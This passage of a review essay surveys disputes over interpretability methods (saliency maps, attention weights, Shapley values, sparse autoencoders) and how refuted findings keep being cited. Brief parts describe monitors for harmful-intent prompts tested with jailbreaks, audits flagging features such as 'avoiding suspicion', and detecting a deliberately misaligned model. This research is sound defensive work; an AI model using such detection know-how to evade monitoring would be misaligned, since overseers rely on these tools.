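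Publicity also helps retractions work. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) found that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction and that their retractions attract more attention. Models of how news spreads through a network predict this, because in them people pass on a retraction more readily if others have heard of the original finding.

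These results probably show the most that a notice can achieve. A retraction is an official and fairly clear verdict, and it often involves misconduct. Most refuted papers never get one, because journals have no reason to withdraw an honest study that later evidence contradicts.

### Unaware or unpersuaded

When authors cite a refuted claim with approval, they clearly disagree with the refutation if they argue against it. If they don't mention it, they may not know about it or may have left it out on purpose.

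In the medical cases, many papers that favoured a treatment after a trial had contradicted it did not cite that trial. Of the 60 papers from 2001 and 2005 that favoured vitamin E, 50 did not cite HOPE. None of the 10 papers that favoured beta-carotene cited the main trial against it, and only one raised any counterargument. For estrogen, 15 of the 29 favourable papers did cite the contradicting trial. Open disagreement was therefore common two years after the estrogen trial but had almost disappeared a decade after the beta-carotene trials.

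In psychology, too, most articles that cited the original studies of ego depletion and facial feedback did not cite the replications. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 papers that cited both an original and its replication but still cited the original favourably, and 31 of these gave a reason. Most of the arguments were about differences in method between the two studies. Only 12 of the 45 articles with counterarguments had an author who had worked on the original or had previously published with its first author, so the defenders were mostly not protecting their own work.

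Several findings suggest that many researchers who cite a refuted paper without mentioning the refutation don't know about it. In the fisheries case, 28% of the papers with a single author mentioned the 2048 projection, compared with 2% of those with ten or more, which were more likely to have an author who knew about the dispute. The projection was also mentioned more often in journals far from ecology, such as those on business or religion. Branch inferred familiarity with the dispute from the number of authors and the type of journal, and did not measure it. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Researchers close to a criticized paper's subject cited the critical letters, while more distant ones overlooked them.

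Ignorance of a refutation can't explain all the citations that follow it. Scientists whose experiments were repeated in the Reproducibility Project almost certainly knew the results. Yet Arslan (2019), in *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?*, found no significant difference in how often they cited their own papers, whether the replication had succeeded or failed. They may have had other reasons to cite themselves, such as describing a procedure. The lower support for vitamin E among papers that cited HOPE is also ambiguous, because authors who already doubted the vitamin had more reason to cite the trial.

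The researchers in these studies did not ask citing authors what they knew. The evidence is consistent with disagreement accounting for up to about half of the favourable citations soon after a refutation appears, and with ignorance being the larger cause several years later. Some of the support would remain even if everyone knew of the refutation. Hardwicke and colleagues mention an experiment in which psychologists reported their beliefs after seeing replication results. Many changed their minds, but only modestly.

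## Saliency maps, attention weights and Shapley values

Researchers have argued for years about whether saliency maps and attention weights explain anything. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) finds that both disputes took a similar course. Developers demonstrated a method in a simple setting, other researchers ran tests that cast doubt on it, and later tests gave such conflicting results that nobody could say which variant to trust for which task. The main negative result on Shapley values is easy to misread, but it is harder to dispute than these test results because it is a mathematical proof.

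### Saliency maps

As Chaszczewicz notes, the developers of early saliency methods had judged them by eye. Adebayo and colleagues designed a test that does not require knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map reflects what a model has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change it. They drew a map for an image using Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, then randomized the weights nearest the output and drew the map again. They continued down through the network in 17 stages until no learned weights were left. In a separate run, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Researchers have since used random models in a similar way to test sparse autoencoders.

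They also shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that depends on the true labels should look different from one from a network trained on them.

The team measured how much a map had changed by ranking its pixels by importance and correlating that ranking with the original one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. They did this once with the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the label, and once without it. They also used two measures of visual similarity.

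The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label.

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomized several blocks of the network, but the correlation that took account of signs fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Someone looking only at which pixels were bright could easily have missed the change. Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure of visual similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals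 as those of guided backpropagation.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector involves no model or training, yet its output for a photo of a bird looks much like a guided backpropagation map, because both trace the bird's outline. A viewer who already knows that the right answer is "bird" will readily take the outline as confirmation that the model relied on the bird.

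"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also showed how edges can appear in a map without any learning. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are switched on. Across an even patch of sky, the same units are on everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. Where the sky meets an object, the pattern of units changes and so does the value, even if the filters are random. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the image. The background pixels of a handwritten digit are zero, so their product is zero too, and the digit's shape shows in the map whatever the model has learned.

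Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had confounded the test. When a picture contains only a digit, the trained network and the random one both respond to the digit, so their maps look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly. They suspected that photographs with one centred object cause the same problem.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained and a random network should give different maps. In one, they placed a rectangle or a circle beside some of the digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the correct label from a fixed group of five categories that included espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, highlighting only the relevant object for the trained networks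 and both objects for an untrained one.

This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model. The evidence consists of example maps from artificial tasks, but one clear counterexample is enough. The original finding still holds for the kind of image Adebayo and colleagues used. When a photograph shows a single centred object, a neat guided backpropagation map is not evidence that the model has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept the basic idea of the check but worry that it is too easy to pass to be useful for choosing between methods.

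Later tests support that worry. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, made small black images containing some combination of a letter, a large box and a small box. They trained networks to follow known rules, such as outputting "yes" only if both boxes are present, and confirmed on new images that the networks followed them. The correct map for that rule highlights only the boxes. When a rule depended on one object, most of the ten saliency methods did reasonably well on average. When it depended on several, no method met their standard of correctness, which required the highlighted area to overlap the correct one by more than half. The failures included methods that had passed the 2018 test. The maps also looked much the same whichever rule the network was following, which is a serious problem for anyone using them to find out what the rule is.

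Other researchers remove the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how much the model's performance drops. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, describes one such experiment by Hooker and colleagues, who retrained the model after each removal and found that several methods performed about as well as a random ranking of pixels. These tests have confounders too, since painting over pixels with a fixed colour can distort the result. Newer versions therefore fill the gaps with more realistic values. For vision transformers, which are image models built on attention, the recommended approach is to block attention to the removed patches, but medical imaging researchers seldom do this.

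### Attention weights

Many papers on language processing present attention weights as showing how a model reasons. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim on tasks such as judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about news stories. They mainly used recurrent networks, which were common at the time. These networks read each text word by word in both directions.

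Their correlation experiment compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output from deleting the word. If attention marks the words that matter, the measures should rank the words similarly. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the label, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in simpler networks that process each word separately. Jain and Wallace suggest that the correlation is lower in recurrent networks because the numbers stored at the position of "waste" also carry information from the words around it, so a large weight there need not mean that the model relied on "waste".

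Their other experiment changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that shifted the emphasis to "was" and left the score at 0.01, firmly negative. Shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the score by 0.006. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights did change the output for these records, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

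Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth for judging attention, and that noise from the many irrelevant words in a text may have lowered the correlations. But gradients and word deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiment convincing but objected to the altered weights. The parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so inserting other weights by hand produces a combination that no trained model would have. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same number.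 They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed tests of their own. In one, they forced the model to give every word equal weight. It did almost as well as before on two sets of news articles, so attention contributed little there, and they dropped those datasets. In another, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary anyway. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.

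Their strongest evidence against the claim that the weights are arbitrary came from a simple model that processes each word separately. They gave this model fixed weights from various sources and measured its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. One source was an "adversary", a complete model trained to make the same predictions as the original but with attention weights as different as possible.

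| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than equal weights or those the simple model learned for itself, so they do contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were a much worse guide to the informative words, except on the anemia records. Yet on full film reviews the adversary itself scored 0.905, about as well as the original model. A recurrent model can therefore work well with misleading attention weights, and its accuracy can't be used to tell whether it has them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that anyone who wants the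 one faithful account of a prediction should be wary of attention weights.

Researchers have since questioned even the experiment that both sides accepted. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites Neely and colleagues, who found that explanation methods often disagree with each other and argued that agreement is a poor test unless one of the methods is known to be right.

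Lopardo and colleagues analysed a small model with one layer of attention, similar to those in current language models. Its output is a sum over the words, in which each word adds its attention weight multiplied by a second number for its contribution to the decision. A heat map of the weights leaves out the second number. If "film" has a weight of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.1, it adds 0.05 to the score. If "dull" has a weight of 0.2 and a contribution of −1, it subtracts 0.2. The heat map would show "film" as more important, although "dull" has four times the effect. It also could not show that "dull" lowers the score, because attention weights are never negative. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of a text, give more useful explanations than attention weights.

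Together these results mean that a heat map of attention weights can't be presented as the reason for a prediction without further evidence, but the weights can still have narrower uses. Lopardo and colleagues mention studies in which the attention weights of BERT, an early transformer language model, reliably reflected grammar. The weights also show which words an attention layer drew on, which an engineer may want to know.

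### Shapley values

As in the example of Anna's loan, Shapley values add up to the difference between a model's output for one case and its output for a baseline (there, the average applicant), a property called completeness. Shapley values are also linear. If a model adds up separate effects of income and age, the score for income depends only on the income part. SHAP, a popular method of calculating Shapley values, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients.

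These properties sound reassuring, and people use the scores to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) describe a cancer research team that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients to a trial had no effect on the survival results. Others use the scores to advise loan applicants rejected by a model on what to change.

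Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly. For any score that a complete and linear method could give the feature, the output rises in one model with that score and falls in another. So no rule for reading the score can be reliable for all models. If a rule correctly identifies 80% of rising cases, its guaranteed success rate on falling cases is at most 20%. Anyone could match those rates by ignoring the score and guessing "rising" 80% of the time.

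The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and to follow a few straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but purely linear models don't, and for them the scores do show the direction correctly.

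An attribution score can mislead about the effect of changing an input. Suppose part of a lending model's output depends on the applicant's savings, x, in units of $10,000, through the formula 0.8x² − x. The baseline is an applicant with no savings, for whom the formula gives 0. Ben has $10,000, so the formula gives −0.2, and by completeness the Shapley value of his savings is also −0.2. Yet saving another $1,000 would raise the result to −0.132, and spending $1,000 would lower it to −0.252. The Shapley value is negative because the curve falls below 0 as savings increase from nothing and is still below 0 at $10,000, although it is rising by then. In a second model that uses the formula −0.2x, the Shapley value of Ben's savings is again −0.2, but saving more would lower his result. Someone who sees only the Shapley value can't distinguish the two models, and so can't tell whether saving more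 would help Ben or hurt him.

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, not that ordinary training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responded noticeably to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance. The networks were small. Each image feature was a single pixel, which few people would ask about in practice, so the tabular results are more relevant to applied work.

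The impossibility may extend to simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different result, that scores for single features fail on very simple functions when the features form a correlated group. It also shows that scores for whole groups of features can avoid this failure, and proposes a model built on them.

A defender of Shapley values can fairly reply that they were never meant to predict the effect of a change. In the earlier example, Anna's income had a Shapley value of 14 points, which correctly describes how her score differs from the average applicant's. The theorem is consistent with that, but it shows that she cannot use the number, with no other knowledge of the model, to work out whether a raise would help. To find that out, she or the lender can change the income figure and run the model again. This takes many runs when many features may interact. Bilodeau and colleagues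 estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model responds to small changes in a group of ten pixels.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Reviews of medical research give the best recent counts. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covers 61. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies that used ordinary photographs, and *Explainable AI in healthcare* covers 36 on imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation.

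| Field | Studies | Grad-CAM and related maps | Attention maps | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | 78 | 48 | 14 | 8 at most |
| Dental imaging | 61 | 43 | 11 | 6 |
| Photographs of the mouth | 127 | 31 | 5 | 3 |
| Healthcare in general | 36 | about 12 | not listed | about 21 |

The dental and general healthcare reviews included only studies that explained their models, so their figures overstate use in those fields as a whole. Many medical AI studies offer no explanation. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of the 213 studies offered one.

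Shapley values are rarer in imaging than in healthcare generally because researchers mostly apply them to tabular data. These counts don't measure how many users draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. The attention maps also come from image models, whereas the 2019 experiments used recurrent networks that process text. Those experiments are a reason to check attention maps on scans, but they don't show that the maps are wrong.

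Grad-CAM, which dominates medical imaging, is one of the methods that passed the 2018 test. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) also found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most common choice in 32 studies of three-dimensional scans. None of the 61 dental studies is listed as using guided backpropagation, the best-known method that failed the test, although other studies still use it, including the glaucoma paper mentioned earlier. The popularity of saliency maps is therefore weak evidence that researchers ignore the 2018 result.

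There is better evidence that researchers who use saliency maps seldom check them. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, a 2025 study of chest X-rays, calls Grad-CAM the "de facto standard" for medical images and uses it to validate its model's behaviour. This relies heavily on a method that may fail when a model combines evidence from several regions. *StoneXAI-Net*, a 2026 study of kidney stones, criticizes explanations in its field for being "demonstrated rather than assessed".

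The dental review lists how each of 61 studies evaluated its explanations, and for 27 of them it gives only "qualitative". The practice does not seem to be declining. It accounts for 10 of the 26 studies published before 2025 and 17 of the 35 published in 2025 and 2026, a difference too small to show a trend.

Of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies, 22 measured whether their explanations were faithful to the model. Those 22 include every study that ran a randomization test, so at most 28% ran one. Only four of the 78 reported evidence from users that the explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them judge when to trust the model.

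## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Saliency maps and attention heat maps had been in use for years before anyone tested them rigorously. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) went from their breakthrough to a series of published failures in about 17 months, and some of the researchers who reported those failures had built the tools themselves.

### How training works, and why laboratories invested

An SAE rewrites a list of numbers from inside a language model as a few active features out of many. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder reads the original list, x, and gives each feature a strength, z, which is zero for most features. A decoder holds one direction for each feature, which is a list of numbers as long as x. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get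 the rebuilt list, x̂. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the original list is (3.0, 4.0) and the rebuilt one is (2.9, 4.2), which gives an error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If two features are active with strengths 2 and 3, and λ is 0.01, the penalty is also 0.05. Activating another feature with strength 1 would add 0.01 to the penalty, so it lowers the total only if it cuts the error by more than 0.01. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit how many features can be active. In either case, training doesn't reward a feature for matching anything the model itself uses.

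Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find the concepts a model uses because of an idea called superposition. According to this idea, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (its individual units) by giving each concept its own direction, and only a few concepts are active at once. A method that rebuilds the model's activity from a few directions, as an SAE does, might then find the ones that represent concepts. Individual neurons seemed a poor alternative. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network reacted to both car fronts and cats' faces, and researchers at Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Early SAEs, trained on small language models, had features for DNA sequences and legal terms.

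When Anthropic announced this work, *Towards Monosemanticity*, it said the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science". It also hoped the method would eventually let people monitor and steer a model from the inside. If the obstacle was engineering, it made sense to build bigger SAEs, and developers soon trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 2.

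### DeepMind's comparison with linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team that had released the Gemma 2 SAEs published a comparison of SAEs with linear probes. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some previously hard task possible. They chose to test whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, a task that people outside interpretability also care about.

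Both methods read the activity at the 20th layer of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter chat model. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The team added jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training, to some harmful prompts. They also placed some harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and included jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from training.

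The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on these new kinds of prompt. A linear probe uses every number in the layer, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The linear probe generalized better instead, scoring 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds. On this scale, 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. No single SAE feature could properly separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training set. Probes that combined about 20 features could, and they also did well on unseen prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds.

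One possible explanation for the gap was that the released SAEs had not been trained on chat conversations. The team trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the model's activations instead of the original activations. With the released SAEs, this lowered the probe's score by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAEs were discarding some useful information.

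The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final test, which presumably helped the linear probe as well.

Smith and colleagues also became less sure of their prediction. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly when limited to a few features. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a description of the model, but it is less useful for safety researchers, since harmful intent is the kind of concept they want to detect.

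### Other tests on known concepts

DeepMind's researchers said that this test alone would not have changed their plans. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had run a similar comparison on a wide variety of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In Smith and colleagues' summary, SAE probes rarely won, and they had an advantage only when many labels were wrong or, possibly, when there were few examples. SAE probes did better on simple datasets for which the SAE had one highly relevant feature. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

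Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering in *AxBench*. Steering means changing a model's internal activity to push its output towards a concept, for example by strengthening a "legal language" feature so that the model writes like a lawyer. They found that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Other teams reported failures when using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model and to detect deception.

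One mildly favourable result came from Anthropic researchers, who found that SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting attempts to misuse biology. Their classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. Kantamneni's team found that this approach could beat a linear probe that reads a single position in the text, but did not consistently beat probes that learn which positions to read.

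DeepMind's team decided to pause fundamental research on SAEs but keep using them as a tool. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be "a magic bullet". They did not advise everyone to stop, but wanted future work to focus less on reconstructing the model's activity slightly more accurately and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. They said a promising new direction could lead them to resume the research.

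### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. They replaced learned parts with random ones, as the 2018 test of saliency maps did.

The first test used artificial data. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs captured about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true features; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, found 99.9% of them.

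Some concepts are much rarer than others in real text, so the team also varied how often the features appeared. All four designs then captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

The team then trained SAEs on the activity of real language models. In some versions, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In others, they let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. In still others, they fixed the random encoder, which determines which texts activate each feature. They still trained the rest of each SAE. The table shows the scores for one design on a small Gemma 2 model.

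| Version | Variation captured | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how accurately a single feature can identify a concept, such as a review's sentiment or a text's language. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. The editing score comes from tests in which the researchers swap feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

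They also measured how readable the features were. One language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to guess which of 100 texts would activate the feature. Its guesses were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 87% for the best partly random one.

These results are damaging, but they don't show that random SAEs do as well as trained ones overall. The headline comparison uses the best random version for each score, and no single random version matched the trained SAE on every score. Across several models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, and they always captured more of the variation. Features were also less readable when the encoder was random, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7.

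The version that did best on editing and readability was also not very random. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of matching any particular concept, but this rules out only a close match. The direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept at a right angle to its starting point, which is a strong resemblance for lists of more than 2,000 numbers. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.31. The scores then fell to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, still fairly close to the trained SAE's 0.72 on both.

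Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting the method. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, and this includes the scores in many papers that present a new SAE design.

### Whether SAEs are good at discovery

In a 2025 position paper, Peng and colleagues offered a more limited defence, arguing that SAEs do poorly at acting on known concepts but can help people discover unknown ones. This fits the comparisons with linear probes, which need labelled examples of a concept, so the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

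The question-mark feature is a good example. DeepMind's team had not set out to check for questions, and doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone. Kantamneni's team also found a hidden flaw in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature predicted grammatical correctness about as well as the official labels did, because so many of the labels were wrong.

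But SAEs may not be necessary for finding accidental patterns in datasets. Kantamneni's team also found them by running an ordinary linear probe over a large amount of general text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind thought this method would have worked on their data too. Both teams' findings were also more about datasets than models. Anyone can check a suspicion about a dataset by reading the data, so it matters little whether the feature that prompted the suspicion reflects how the model works. Smith's team even suggested using a small model's SAE to find faults in the training data for a probe on a larger model.

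Discoveries about the model itself are harder to verify. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of a network that has learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon.) If SAEs mostly find common features, as the artificial data suggest, they may also miss rare ones, which could include a dangerous habit that a model seldom shows.

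Companies have nevertheless used SAEs to look for unexpected behaviour. Anthropic used one in 2026 to examine Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to pick out the features that most influenced the model's behaviour. This excludes features that merely accompany a behaviour, but it doesn't confirm that the labels are right.

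Anthropic has also developed a competitor to SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the original model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to rebuild that activity from the description. They note that SAE features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage and are sometimes hard to interpret. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, also led the 2025 probing study.

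The new tool helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in other languages. In another test, automated auditors using the tool were better than those using baseline methods at identifying why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly.

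The descriptions can include false details, such as a king the text never mentions, and the tool's training, like an SAE's, rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. The team therefore checked its conclusions with other methods. The case for SAEs as discovery tools is reasonable, and better than the case for using them as detectors. But most of the evidence consists of individual successes, and supporters still need to show how often SAEs find something important that cheaper or newer tools would miss.

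### Back to single neurons

In 2026 several teams went back to studying neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computations with as few active neurons as SAE features. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu had also worked on the steering test that SAEs lost.

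In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence, including a 2020 article in which a "car" feature in an image model appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. On a second look, no later part of the network recovered the car feature from those neurons, and as far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published another example in which a later part does recover a feature spread this way.

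Cammarata estimates that in one open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata calls the audits behind the new figures preliminary, and the results depend on how much weak activity is ignored and what counts as a single function.

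*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows how much the definition matters. One neuron in the study makes the word "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about John the Evangelist. The neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output. Using the second definition, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Some of the apparent improvement since 2023 therefore comes from the change in definition.

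Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence for Goodfire's position in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts they studied of a 35-billion-parameter model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though comparing against random text made the task easier. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron with a simulation based only on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off that such a simulation could have repaired.

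These sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone trying to follow every step of a large model's computation would still have to examine a great many neurons.

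Neurons have also been tested against the baseline that SAEs failed to beat. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. These results make a stronger practical case for neurons than SAEs had in 2025, partly because neurons need no additional training.

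### Who changed course

DeepMind's team changed its research plans soon after its own negative results and publicly explained why. Goodfire also moved away from SAEs, though less directly. It had built an SAE for Llama 3 and promoted it in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*. In March 2026, two of its researchers discussed a shift towards studying geometric patterns in models' activity in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire's work on neurons appeared that autumn. Cammarata's main argument concerns superposition, so SAEs' losses to linear probes may have had little to do with the work on neurons. Anthropic kept using SAEs in audits while its researchers worked on possible replacements.

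Researchers who design SAEs have changed less, though they do not ignore the problems. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a new design that addresses SAEs' known tendencies to confuse overlapping features and to learn rare ones slowly. One member of the team, David Chanin, had already published several papers on how SAEs go wrong. The team tested the design on artificial data with known features, which is an improvement on judging an SAE by how well it rebuilds a model's activity.

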